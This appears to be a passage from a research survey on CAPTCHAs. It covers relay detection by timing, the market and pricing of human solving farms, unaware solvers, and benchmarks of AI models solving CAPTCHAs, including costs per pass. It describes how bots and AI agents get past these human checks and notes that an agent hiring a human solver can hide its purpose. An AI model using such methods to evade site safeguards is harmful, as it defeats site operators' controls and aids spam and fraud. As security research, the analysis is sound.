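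In *Dynamic Cognitive Game CAPTCHA Usability and Detection of Streaming-Based Farming*, Mohamed, Gao and colleagues (2014) rejected timing alone as a robust test for relayed answers. They cited earlier research on commercial solving services, in which about 70% of answers were correct and arrived within 30 seconds, less time than most websites allowed. They also reviewed existing text, image, video and audio CAPTCHAs and concluded that a time limit was the only way a site could use them to detect a relay.

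### Puzzles with many steps

To make the delay easier to detect, Truong, Turner and Zou (2011), in *Icaptcha*, split the CAPTCHA into a series of interactions between the visitor and the server, which timed each click. Over several clicks, a steady delay adds up faster than random variation does. Suppose a person's click times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds and the relay adds 0.2 seconds to each click. After one click, the delay is half a standard deviation. After 16 clicks, the total delay is 3.2 seconds and the standard deviation of the total time is 1.6 seconds, so the delay is two standard deviations.

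Truong and colleagues reported that their design detected attacks effectively and was easy to use. But the benefit of extra clicks depends on where the solver is. With a solver in the same country, the relay might add 0.02 seconds per click, and the total delay after 16 clicks would be only a fifth of a standard deviation. Extra clicks also make some honest visitors look more like relays, because someone with a tremor or a slow connection is slow on every click.

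In game CAPTCHAs, by contrast, a late answer is wrong. In the 2013 study cited in the first section, Mohamed and colleagues built four small games in which objects drift around a window and the player drags the right ones to a target, for example ships to the sea or a bone to a dog. Forty people, mostly students, played them directly. They finished every game, in average times between 4.4 and 9.1 seconds.

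The researchers then tested the simplest relay, in which a bot sends a still picture to a solver and uses the position that the solver clicks. The test favoured the attacker because the twenty solvers were mostly young computer science students and sat at the same machine as the bot, so there was no network delay. They still took more than two seconds on average to react. At the speeds the researchers used, an object moves about 26 to 125 pixels in that time, in a window 130 pixels high. Depending on the game, 9% to 40% of the relayed attempts failed to finish within a minute, and the average time was 26 to 47 seconds.

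The relayed players also made far more wrong moves. In three of the games, more than half of their drags missed, compared with 3% to 9% in direct play. Mohamed and colleagues noted that a site could stop such a relay by limiting the number of attempts, without timing them. But they also wrote a program that played the games without human help. Once it had learned a game, it won every time, in 6.9 seconds on average. This is as fast as an honest player, so the CAPTCHA resisted relays but failed to exclude software.

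### Traces of a streamed game

An attacker can also stream the whole game to the solver as live video and send the solver's mouse movements back. The 2014 study tested this with 120 online workers. Forty played directly, and 80 played through a remote connection to a computer in Alabama, 60 from outside the United States and 20 from inside it.

The distant players did worse. Those with a full-sized game averaged 21.5 to 34 seconds when they succeeded, compared with 8.5 to 15 seconds for direct play, and failed 15% to 38% of games. Shrinking the window to reduce the amount of data did not help them much. Players in the United States took 14 to 17.5 seconds, and in three of the four games the difference from direct play was not statistically significant.

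Mohamed and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into groups, on seven features of each player's behaviour. The most useful feature was how players behaved after trying to grab a moving object and missing. A direct player notices the miss immediately and lets go, while a remote player sees it late and keeps dragging for longer. The classifier therefore uses the delay between a player's action and seeing its result, so the length of the game matters less.

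The table shows how well this worked. The researchers reported the accuracy figures. The shares of relays accepted are estimates based on their published error rates and group sizes, and cover only players who finished within the one-minute limit.

| Game | Accuracy, distant solvers | Distant relays accepted | Accuracy, nearby solvers | Nearby relays accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 95% | 7% | 79% | 72% |
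| Parking | 86% | 32% | 77% | 68% |
| Shapes | 86% | 25% | 76% | 62% |
| Ships | 93% | 8% | 77% | 68% |

The classifiers accepted at least 95% of honest players in every game, which was the researchers' priority, but they also accepted about two thirds of relays to nearby solvers. Because honest players outnumbered nearby relays in the data, a site that accepted everyone would have been 66% to 71% accurate. The classifiers' accuracy of 76% to 79% was a small improvement on that.

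Even the results for distant solvers are probably optimistic. For each game, the researchers tried 1,016 combinations of features and settings on the records of fewer than 75 players and reported the best. With so many attempts on so little data, some combinations will do well by luck. The method also detects remote control in general, not just relays. An employee who uses an office computer through a remote desktop plays the game with the same lag as a paid solver, and would probably fail too.

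### Deadlines and expiring tokens

Sites and CAPTCHA providers use time more simply by setting a challenge deadline, which limits how long the visitor may take to answer, and a token lifetime, such as reCAPTCHA's two minutes, which limits how long the resulting pass stays valid.

The token lifetime does almost nothing to stop a live relay. The two-minute clock starts when the solver passes the test, and sending the token back from the far side of the world takes only about 0.2 seconds. The expiry does stop a service from collecting passes while its workers are idle and selling them later. The attacker therefore needs a solver available when the token is needed, which makes relaying less convenient but doesn't make it detectable.

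A challenge deadline limits how long an agent can wait for a solver, and it also stops slow software, as it did the Anthropic model in the image test. But to catch a service that usually answers within 30 seconds, the deadline would have to be shorter than 30 seconds, and the averages in the first table show that many honest people would miss it. Participants in the study by Searles and colleagues took an average of 42.7 seconds on the slowest type of CAPTCHA.

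The two game studies show how easily a designer can set a deadline too low. In 2013, Mohamed and colleagues suggested a limit of 20 to 30 seconds, mainly to interrupt their own program while it was still learning a game. The students, four fifths of whom were 18 to 24 years old, had finished the hardest game in 9.1 seconds on average, less than half that limit. A year later, online workers who played a version of the same game directly and finished it took 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4, so a 20-second limit would have been well within their normal range.

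Short deadlines harm disabled people most. In an earlier study that Searles and colleagues compare with their own, blind participants took 50.9 seconds on average, while the average for distorted text was 9.9 seconds. A 30-second limit would turn away the average blind visitor in that study, and it would not reliably admit those who ask for help. The AppleVis contributor whose volunteer read out the code in under 30 seconds took about as long as a commercial solving service, so a site can't use a deadline to stop the paid solver and admit the volunteer.

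### A test that only agents pass

Timing works much better when the aim is to keep people out. Some websites are now meant only for AI agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote. Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA for these sites. It reverses the usual CAPTCHA by setting a time limit that an agent can meet and a person can't.

The test has three rounds. In each, the server sends a dense technical text and a question, and the visitor must return a short answer within 15 seconds. Later texts refer back to earlier ones, so the visitor has to remember them. Each answer requires combining details from several paragraphs, which is meant to defeat a simple script that searches for keywords.

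Xu and colleagues estimate the shortest time a person could need by adding up reading, deciding and typing. Their texts average 682 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and people read about five tokens per second:

682 / 5 + 0.35 + 10 / 0.9 ≈ 148 seconds per round

Here 0.35 seconds is the minimum time for a decision, and the last term is the time for typing a ten-token answer. In the trials, Anthropic's Claude Code took a median of 7.1 seconds. With a gap between 7 and 148 seconds, the differences between individuals that undermined the timing argument for ordinary CAPTCHAs hardly matter. Network delay matters even less, and the server subtracts an estimate of it.

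The gap is large, but the evidence for it is limited. No person took the test, and the estimate for humans assumes that they read every word. Someone who read the question first and skimmed for the answer might do better, but would have to be about ten times faster than the estimate to pass. The agents stayed within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions, but this doesn't show whether their answers were correct. Wrong answers ended some sessions early, leaving 47 recorded rounds out of a possible 60. A session can lose at most two rounds this way, so at least seven of the 20 did not reach the third round.

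A strict time limit also excludes some of the visitors the test is meant to admit, as it does with ordinary CAPTCHAs. An agent on a slower model or a busy server may miss the 15-second limit. The researchers estimate that a limit between about 16 and 89 seconds would be long enough for over 95% of agents and too short for over 95% of people.

None of this prevents a relay, because a person who wants to enter an agents-only site can forward the test to an agent, which answers in about seven seconds. That leaves almost eight seconds to spare, enough for about 40 network round trips to the far side of the world. Xu and colleagues argue that a person who takes part in any step will be too slow, and that if a model handles the whole test on its own, an agent has passed, as intended. They concede that they cannot exclude a person who uses outside tools to meet the time limit.

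Their reply is right about who answered, but the site's operators also want to know who will use the account afterwards. Once the agent has passed the test, the person can take over and post as an agent, just as an agent can take over a session after its user has passed a CAPTCHA.

Xu and colleagues also propose that two agents could test each other when they first meet, without any central authority. A simple script placed between two genuine agents could defeat this test by passing each one's questions to the other and relaying the answers. Each agent would receive correct answers well within the time limit, even though the script could not have produced any of them itself.

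## People who solve CAPTCHAs for others, paid or unaware

A website can rarely tell from the delay that someone else answered its CAPTCHA, so the main limit on relaying is the cost of finding a solver. Attackers usually pay for one. CAPTCHA farms advertise their prices, so anyone can estimate which sites are worth attacking despite the CAPTCHA.

### The market for answers

A farm connects customers and workers who never deal with each other. The customer typically runs a program that opens email accounts or posts comments in bulk. When the program reaches a CAPTCHA, it forwards the challenge to the farm, which queues it and passes it to a worker logged in to a separate website. The farm then returns the worker's answer to the program. In 2010 a farm called DeCaptcher charged customers $2 per thousand answers, while PixProfit, the affiliated site that recruited its workers, paid them $1 per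 thousand.

In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) made what was, as far as they knew, the first detailed measurement of the market for paid CAPTCHA solving. The earliest trace of it they found was a 2006 advertisement for a full-time solver, which drew bids of about one cent per CAPTCHA. In March 2008 many security researchers assumed that spammers had written programs to pass the tests on webmail sites. According to The Register (2008), the Google engineer Brad Taylor thought people were solving them, because the rate of bogus sign-ups varied with the time of day and with when people left work in particular places.

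Motoyama and colleagues took part on both sides of the market. As customers, they chose eight farms with prices from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs and sent each one a CAPTCHA every five minutes for up to four months. The images came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. They treated the most common answer to each image as the correct one. When they checked about a thousand images by hand, this rule failed for just over 8%. They also interviewed the owner of one farm, whom they call Mr. E.

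Researchers joined two CAPTCHA-solving farms as workers to see which puzzles arrived. They didn't want to help attackers by solving any, so they paid the farm each puzzle came from to solve it. One of the farm's regular workers then did so, as would have happened without the researchers.

Between 86% and 90% of answers were correct at seven of the eight farms, and about 80% were correct at the eighth. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters of answers arrived within 20 seconds. The largest farm solved 27 to 41 CAPTCHAs per second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working at once. Answers took about five seconds longer at busy times, and some farms let customers bid for priority. Raising the bid at one of them from $2 to $5 increased the rate from 8 to 18 answers per second.

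The farms also adapted to new puzzles. In December 2009 Microsoft began using Asirra on one of its sites, a test that asks visitors to pick out the cats among photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later DeCaptcher was selling Asirra answers at $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Its workers got 46.5% of the researchers' Asirra puzzles right, in a median time of 39 seconds.

To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent images containing number words in 21 languages. Many workers could read Chinese, and smaller groups could read Russian, Hindi or Tamil. The researchers also used an image to ask for the current time. Of the 1,583 replies that gave a time, 78% matched the time zone that covers China.

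Farms used people because software was a worse investment. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a program costing $10,000 and solving 30% of puzzles would need about 65 million attempts before it was cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per thousand. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time." XRumer, a program for spamming forums, added access to human farms in 2009 after its makers had spent years writing their own solvers. The estimate is for a program built for one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't apply to general-purpose AI models, which need no new development for each design.

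### Prices and pay since 2010

*I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver* describes how Dan Woods, head of intelligence at the security company F5, signed up with a Russian CAPTCHA farm in 2021 as both a worker and a customer. He earned two thirds of a cent for solving 22 text CAPTCHAs. He calculated that eleven hours of nonstop work would earn $1.20 for text CAPTCHAs or $2.02 for reCAPTCHA, which takes about twice as long. Workers received about 40% of what customers paid for text CAPTCHAs and 34% for reCAPTCHA. F5's article misstates these shares as 4% and 3.4%.

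The next table also draws on *C-FRAME*, a 2024 study of two farms by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues. All prices are in dollars per thousand answers.

| Year | Customer pays | Worker receives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | not reported | up to $10 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2010 | usually $2, sometimes $1 | $0.50–$1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2021, text | $0.75 | $0.30 | F5 |
| 2021, reCAPTCHA | $2.99 | $1.01 | F5 |
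| 2024, behavioural CAPTCHAs | $1–$4 | not reported | Nguyen and colleagues |

Pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell sharply between 2007 and 2010 as farms shifted recruiting from eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. At one farm, the hundred highest earners averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 after the farm cut its bonuses. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the only way to earn real money was to recruit many other workers to solve CAPTCHAs for one's own account.

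Customer prices have changed much less. In 2026 Paul and colleagues gave a range of $1 to $4 per thousand and called it stable. Nguyen and colleagues had reported the same range two years earlier, so it may not be a new observation. Even so, an answer still costs a fraction of a cent after a change in CAPTCHA design that forced farms to rebuild their systems.

### How farms revealed their targets

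When distorted text was the usual test, a farm only had to show its worker a picture. A behavioural CAPTCHA can't be solved this way, because the provider also observes how the visitor behaves. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the customer's request now has to identify the page under attack. The worker's software then gets the test directly from the provider as if the worker were visiting that page, and the farm sends the customer the resulting token.

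The game CAPTCHAs described earlier were meant to detect remote solvers by their lag, but a worker who receives the game directly from the provider plays without that lag. Nguyen and colleagues therefore criticise such designs for defending against a kind of relay that farms don't use.

The researchers also used worker accounts to see which sites the farms' customers were attacking. They opened four accounts at two farms and recorded the web address that came with each job. Their system then altered the target site's identifier, so the provider refused to issue a puzzle and the farm's software went on to the next job. Unlike Motoyama and colleagues, they paid the farms nothing. They expected the farms to ban the accounts for so many errors, but neither did.

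The system ran from March to August 2023, with a two-month gap when the university's network failed. In 92 days it recorded 425,257 requests against 1,417 sites, about 4,600 a day. Three of the researchers then visited the pages of the more frequent targets and searched for related tools and news to work out what the attackers wanted from each. They grouped the purposes as follows.

| Group | Requests | Sites | Examples |
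|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | 327,242 | 63 | fake accounts on social networks, games and email |
| Abuse | 66,549 | 245 | free trials, visa appointments, delivery shifts |
| Grey or benign | 9,892 | 111 | downloads of court and tax records |
| Fraud | 8,084 | 45 | concert tickets, benefit claims, gift cards |

The timing of the requests supports these interpretations. Requests targeting a Brazilian ticket seller came when tickets for Taylor Swift's concerts went on sale, and false claims on three legal settlements came just before the deadlines. One research group confirmed that bots had stopped its online survey.

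The total is less informative about how often attacks succeed, because a request that the researchers' software dropped may have gone to another worker, and the target site may have recognised the bot by other signs even after accepting the token. The two farms may also not be typical. Twitter accounted for 255,480 requests, or 60% of the total, so a change in one large customer's business could have altered the results considerably. At $1 to $4 per thousand, the Twitter requests would have cost about $255 to $1,020.

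### When an attack pays

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA should be judged as an economic hurdle. An attack is worthwhile if

V > p / s + c

where V is the average value of one pass to the attacker, p is the price of one answer, s is the share of answers that are correct and arrive in time, and c covers the other costs per pass, such as internet connections and stolen passwords. In their example, a farm charges $2 per thousand and 70% of its answers are usable, so a thousand usable answers cost $2 / 0.70 = $2.86. The 70% is an illustrative figure. At the largest farm, about 88% of answers were correct and 90% arrived within 25 seconds, so roughly 79% were usable within that time.

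Dividing by s slightly overstates the cost, because customers didn't have to pay for wrong answers. But wrong answers can still add to c, because many forums block an internet address after five to seven failed attempts.

At F5's price for reCAPTCHA and a success rate of 87%, one pass costs $0.00299 / 0.87, or about 0.34 cents. Whether this deters an attacker depends on the target.

Motoyama and colleagues cite an estimate that one spam email for medicines brings in about $0.00001 on average. If each reader of a spam comment is worth the same, the comment needs about 340 readers just to pay for solving the CAPTCHA, and a comment on an obscure blog won't get them. This fits the researchers' view that a CAPTCHA may be enough to protect such blogs. However, some spammers post comments to raise a website's search ranking, which can work without any readers.

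An email account is a more attractive target because it can be used repeatedly. If a CAPTCHA costs 0.34 cents to solve, the account recovers that cost after about 340 messages. An account that sends a thousand messages before the provider closes it brings in about three times the cost. In 2010, when answers were cheaper, the researchers estimated that an account would break even after about 100 messages. They warned that the estimate relied on a single study of a kind of spam that is less likely to reach an inbox than spam sent from webmail.

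The identity frauds that Nguyen and colleagues recorded included requests against Bank of America's website. If we assume that one in a thousand stolen passwords works and that each working one yields $500, an attempt is worth 50 cents on average, while the CAPTCHA costs 0.34 cents. The farm would have to charge about 145 times as much to make the attack unprofitable. Whether the attack is profitable therefore depends almost entirely on the attacker's other costs, c, which include the price of the passwords, any one-time code the bank requires, and the difficulty of moving the money without getting caught.

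*Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* (2023), by the security company Trend Micro, describes a surge of CAPTCHA-solving requests aimed at the registration page of a raffle for Murakami.Flowers, a collection of tradable digital tokens by the artist Takashi Murakami. Winners could buy a token for 0.108 ether, a cryptocurrency, and some tokens later sold for up to 5 ether. Even if ether were worth only $1,000 and one entry in ten thousand won, an entry would be worth about 49 cents at the top resale price. Trend Micro couldn't identify the people responsible but believes they meant to resell the tokens.

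### Solvers who don't know what they are solving

On a typical job, a worker at a CAPTCHA farm can't see whether the answer will open a spammer's account or help someone ask a people-search site to delete their records. Nguyen and colleagues counted 19 requests for the latter purpose. Farms say little about how the answers will be used when they recruit workers. The farm Woods joined told workers that solving CAPTCHAs would help them learn English. An AI agent that hires someone through an online marketplace can also leave out its purpose.

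The law has mostly been applied to sellers. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a default judgment against a company that sold software for getting past its CAPTCHA, under a law against circumventing copyright protection. Motoyama and colleagues thought a CAPTCHA-solving farm might be liable under the same law, but that applying it to individual workers would be a stretch.

Other solvers don't know they are working for someone. In October 2007 the security company Trend Micro analysed a malicious program that offered photographs of a woman called Melissa, who took off a piece of clothing each time the user solved a CAPTCHA. The CAPTCHAs came from Yahoo's sign-up pages, so the users were helping spammers open accounts, as Virus Bulletin's *Melissa has users CAPTCHA'd* (2007) reports. The program was rare, and the few companies that had detected it rated it low-risk, according to The Register's *Virtual!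 stripper! game! targets! Yahoo!* (2007). Most copies were on computers that other malicious software had already infected.

Two years later Trend Micro reported on Koobface, a network of infected computers whose owners saw a CAPTCHA disguised as a Microsoft system message. Motoyama and colleagues cite this case but doubt that unaware solvers played a large part in the market, because the CAPTCHA requests annoy people, who then look for the cause and remove it.

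Egele, Bilge and colleagues (2010) tested in *CAPTCHA Smuggling* whether a less obtrusive version would avoid this problem. In a 2009 experiment, a browser add-on showed people extra CAPTCHAs that seemed to come from the sites they were using, mainly Facebook. Some participants were the researchers' friends, who knew only that the add-on wouldn't steal their data. Others installed it because a web page told them they needed it to watch a video, and the researchers built in a way to inform them afterwards.

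Of 167 CAPTCHAs shown to 17 people, participants solved 126, got 9 wrong and left 32 unanswered. A correct answer took 11 seconds on average, about as long as at a good CAPTCHA farm. Participants kept answering even when half of the monitored actions triggered a CAPTCHA, the highest rate tested, but that test involved only three people and lasted two days. The experiment showed that people can answer a relayed CAPTCHA without noticing anything unusual, but it was too small to show how many would keep doing so for weeks.

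Egele and colleagues estimated that an attacker who controlled 10,000 infected computers and got two CAPTCHA answers a day from each could earn $2,000 a day. They valued each answer at ten cents, the lowest price of a stolen email login. But the attacker could buy those 20,000 answers from a CAPTCHA farm for $20 to $40. Using the infected computers instead saves little for someone who already controls 10,000 of them, and each extra CAPTCHA gives a computer's owner another reason to suspect an infection. These drawbacks probably explain the small role of unaware solvers better than any difficulty in deceiving them.

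Attackers also use unaware people for their internet connections. In 2023 Trend Micro described free programs that covertly route other people's web traffic through a user's computer. The company saw requests to a CAPTCHA farm pass through such computers. A paid worker solved the CAPTCHA, and an unaware user supplied a home IP address that didn't look like a bot's. Websites also block suspicious addresses, and this arrangement weakens that defence.

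Which defences work depends on what the solver knows. Egele and colleagues suggested that a site's users each choose a personal background picture for all their CAPTCHAs, so that they would notice if one relayed from another site lacked it. This can't work with paid CAPTCHA-farm workers, who expect to solve strangers' puzzles. It is also awkward for the site under attack, because the defence has to be in place on whichever other site the attacker is imitating.

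### Is raising the cost enough?

Providers can reasonably reply that they never promised to keep out attackers who pay people. In 2010 Macduff Hughes, an engineering director at Google, said in a New York Times story reprinted by Deccan Herald that the company wanted to make mass account creation less attractive, and that spammers' need to pay for answers "proves that the tool is working." Luis von Ahn, who helped invent the CAPTCHA, said the cost should restrict farms' business to profitable spammers. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers behind the 2010 study, similarly said in a 2010 UC San Diego post that CAPTCHAs don't keep the bad guys out but do keep the problem under control.

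Without a CAPTCHA, posting a comment or creating an account costs an attacker almost nothing, so paying even a third of a cent to have a CAPTCHA solved makes many of these comments and accounts unprofitable. Data from Mr. E's farm also suggest that the cost filters customers. Five to ten of his thousands of customers generated 75% of the traffic, as one would expect if only efficient operations can make money at scale.

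Krebs objected that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. This is too strong for targets worth little to an attacker, but solvers' low pay does set the price of a pass. A site can make its puzzles longer, but low wages keep the extra cost to the attacker small, and honest visitors have to spend the extra time too. If a visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, a reCAPTCHA image puzzle that takes 20 seconds, typical in the study by Searles and colleagues, costs that visitor about eight cents, some 24 times what an attacker pays for a pass. F5 similarly calls CAPTCHAs a speed bump for motivated attackers that causes considerable friction for customers.

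CAPTCHAs also don't slow an attack much. Each answer takes 10 to 20 seconds, but a farm solves many at once. Motoyama and colleagues measured two rates at the largest farm. At the lower one, 27 answers per second, 100,000 answers would take about an hour.

The providers' defence is strongest when the CAPTCHA is only the first of several checks. Hughes described it as one of several tools and mentioned confirmation codes sent by text message. Motoyama and colleagues proposed giving everyone a CAPTCHA and adding a more burdensome check only when an account or address approaches the attacker's break-even point. An email provider could, for example, ask for a phone number after the first hundred messages. Google was already demanding text-message codes when several sign-ups came from the same address. Underground sellers had usually asked $8 per thousand Gmail accounts, but after this change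 the accounts were hard to get at any price. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the second check raised attackers' costs far more than the CAPTCHA had.

Providers could also make farms' answers less reliable, which would lower s in the formula. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a provider pose as a worker, as they did, and return marked tokens. When a bot presented one, the provider would recognise it and warn the website. If this spoiled half of a farm's answers, the price of a usable pass would only double, to about 0.7 cents. The larger benefit would be that each marked token exposes a bot, and the site can then look for other accounts with the same technical traits. Three large CAPTCHA providers met the researchers to discuss their findings, and one was interested in using the data to train its own bot detection. A farm could respond by banning workers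 whose answers keep failing.

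## AI models as the solvers

CAPTCHA farms sell human answers for a fraction of a cent each, so they are useful to an AI agent only if a model can't solve the tests as well or as cheaply. The 2010 cost estimate that favoured human workers compared them only with purpose-built software, so a new comparison with general-purpose models is needed.

### How often models solve the puzzle

In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), Teoh, Lin and colleagues introduced Halligan, a solver that relies on a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. They also ran it in human CAPTCHA farms for 30 days, where it solved 70.6% of the puzzles that were new to it. Most of the farms measured in 2010 got between 86% and 90% right, so Halligan was less accurate than a human worker but could already do the job.

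Later models did better on some puzzles but still failed badly on others. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models on ten kinds of puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest model averaged 9.4%. Even Opus 4.6 solved only 55.5% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in a given order.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, found a similar divide when they gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types. The models could recognise an animal or a street object about as quickly and cheaply as a person. They often failed at placing a dot exactly, adding up dice or clicking things in order. In many of these cases, their written reasoning was sound but the coordinates or the count were wrong. When Wang and colleagues redesigned an animal-picking puzzle to require exact placement and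 counting, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%.

Some of the weaknesses of those 2025 models persist. The best system in *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solved 46.8% of 225 interactive puzzles, beating a commercial browser agent running on the same models by more than 20 percentage points. Counting, geometry and ordered steps remained the main obstacles. *DarKnight* (2026) covers CAPTCHAs from the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software. On the heavily defended ones, most general models scored between 22% and 46%, and Claude Opus 5 scored under 50%. Several models scored above 80% on plainer text puzzles.

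The newest figures come from *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers consider the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks largely solved, so they wrote 125 new puzzles that test spatial understanding, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. Each model tried three versions of every puzzle, using only screenshots, clicks and drags, with no time limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 74.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 65.3%, while people passed 94.1% of the time and took 33 seconds on average. Kimi K3, the best model with downloadable weights, passed 32% of the time.

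A gap of 20 points is less protection than it seems if a site lets visitors try again. If a solver succeeds with probability p on each puzzle and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, report that their solver for Google's reCAPTCHA got 58% of one type of image puzzle right and 43.5% of the other, yet passed 92.6% of 500 sessions on live sites. A solver with a 58% chance on each puzzle would also pass 92.6% of the time if it had three independent tries and needed only one correct answer. The repetition that von Ahn and colleagues proposed lowers a solver's pass rate, because it requires several correct answers instead of one.

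GPT-6 Astra's failures cluster on particular puzzles, however. It solved all three versions of 58.4% of the puzzles, compared with the roughly 41% expected if its failures were independent. It did worst on puzzles in which objects move, passing 52% of them, while people passed almost 95%. A site could show only the kinds of puzzle that models fail, and retries would then help a bot much less.

That advantage may not last, because a provider's endless supply of new puzzles can also be used to train solvers. When Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on puzzles from their own generator, its pass rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3's. An attacker would not have the provider's generator, but could collect examples from the live site.

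Changing the pictures in an existing puzzle delays solvers even less. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) tested a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters, and it classified 85.4% of images correctly across 16 kinds of object. Deliberately distorted images cut the accuracy of its fast component from 83% to 0%, but it recovered without human help, and did so every month in a simulated year in which the provider kept producing new distortions. The 85.4% rate is for single images, so a nine-image puzzle would be harder to solve than that figure suggests.

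### What a model's answer costs

Sivakorn and Gottlieb put Halligan's cost at $0.024 per challenge, which comes to about $40 per thousand passes at its success rate of 0.607. Salman and Bicakci give the same cost as $2.40 per hundred solutions, which would make it $24 per thousand passes if that figure already includes failures. A human farm's price, calculated the same way in the previous section, is about $3.40 per thousand passes. Halligan was therefore 7 to 12 times as expensive as a person, and it was not faster, with a median of 21.8 seconds per challenge. Salman and Bicakci also list Oedipus, another solver from 2025, at $3 to $13 per hundred. It solved 63.5% of reasoning puzzles and took more than 100 seconds on each.

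The solver that Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested in 2026 uses free models that run on an ordinary laptop, so it has no fee per answer, but the laptop and electricity cost roughly $1.60 per thousand sessions. This estimate assumes a $1,000 laptop that lasts three years, draws 50 watts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and spends two minutes on each session, the time after which an idle reCAPTCHA challenge expires. At that rate it handles 720 sessions a day, and each thousand sessions costs $1.27 for the laptop and $0.33 for electricity.

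| Solver | Cost per thousand attempts | Success rate | Cost per thousand passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human farm, reCAPTCHA (2021 price) | $2.99 | 87% | $3.44 |
| Halligan, 26 types of puzzle | $24 | 60.7% | $39.54 |
| Oedipus, reasoning puzzles | $30–130 | 63.5% | $47–205 |
| Free models on a laptop, reCAPTCHA | about $1.60 | 92.6% | about $1.73 |

On this estimate, a model now costs about half as much as a person for solving reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, whereas people used to be cheaper. The saving is small in absolute terms, and the laptop is slow, while the largest farm measured in 2010 could deliver 720 answers in under half a minute. The result also applies only to one provider's puzzles. For unfamiliar puzzles, an attacker would need a larger model, which is still expensive to use. Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that a commercial AI assistant cost between about $0.08 and $0.66 per reCAPTCHA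 challenge, or $80 to $660 per thousand, before counting failures.

Comparing farms with models is also getting harder because farms use models themselves. Wang and colleagues note that commercial solving services have begun to combine the two. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of seven such services, which range from $0.10 to $5 per thousand puzzles. At the lowest price, a person who solved a puzzle every 14 seconds, the median response time in 2010, would bring in less than three cents an hour before the service took its share, so software almost certainly does the work at that price.

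These differences matter to someone who needs a hundred thousand accounts, but hardly to a person whose assistant meets one CAPTCHA while booking a table. Having a model solve it costs $0.08 to $0.66, which is little compared with the value of the user's time, and the agent doesn't need an account with a solving service. This kind of agent may still turn to a person because models fail that type of puzzle, the site rejects a correct answer, or the developer has told the agent not to solve it.

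### Correct answers that don't get the agent in

Many sites check how a visitor reached an answer as well as the answer itself. In the dynamic version of the *HLL* benchmark, an attempt succeeds only if the answer is correct and the recorded clicks, drags and timing are consistent with someone actually solving the puzzle. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used this version, mostly at its harder settings, to measure how often an agent solves the puzzle but is still rejected.

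They ran GPT-5.5 on 90 tasks with an existing agent program called MobileAgent. It passed 60. In 13 of the 30 failures the answer was correct and the check on the interaction rejected it. The model therefore found the right answer in 73 of the 90 tasks, or 81%, and the site would have admitted it in 82% of those:

60/90 = 73/90 × 60/73 ≈ 0.81 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67

A benchmark that checked only answers would thus have counted more than two fifths of the failures as successes. Song and colleagues' own program, SolveBind, coordinates what an agent has worked out with what it does on the page. It passed 7 of the 13 rejected tasks and 72 of the 90 overall. The difference between the two programs shows that part of the gap comes from the software around the model, so improving that software can narrow the gap without a better model.

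Claude Opus 4.6's results varied widely with the test conditions. It averaged 90% on clean pages where only the answer counted, but between 34% and 39% with the two better agent programs in this later study. The later tests were also harder and surrounded the puzzle with distracting content, so the check on behaviour explains only part of the drop. These tests all ran in a local copy of the benchmark, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test against the detectors companies deploy, which may check for other things.

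An agent can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) reports tests on puzzles in which the visitor turns the middle of a picture until it lines up with the rest. A small conventional program solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven on its own, in 67 seconds each. The researchers then let several models call the program and use its answer. GPT-4o and two versions of Grok passed the answers on unchanged and scored 100%. Gemini sometimes replaced them with its own and scored 80%.

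The reason was a flaw in the puzzles. In one case the picture lined up best at about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the correct answer was 135. Gemini noticed the misalignment and chose 315 instead, which was far worse. When the researchers gave Gemini the exact angle, it accepted every answer. In *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, Pogorelec (2026) draws a general lesson for people who use a language model to supervise a tool that already works, but the evidence is two lost answers out of ten.

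In the same study, models also failed puzzles after finding the right answer. Grok correctly described the one broken ring in an image as a cyan ring low in the centre, but gave coordinates too imprecise to click it. One version found all the insects in a grid but reported square 4 as square 5. Its score on the insect puzzles rose from 10% to 90% with its reasoning mode switched on.

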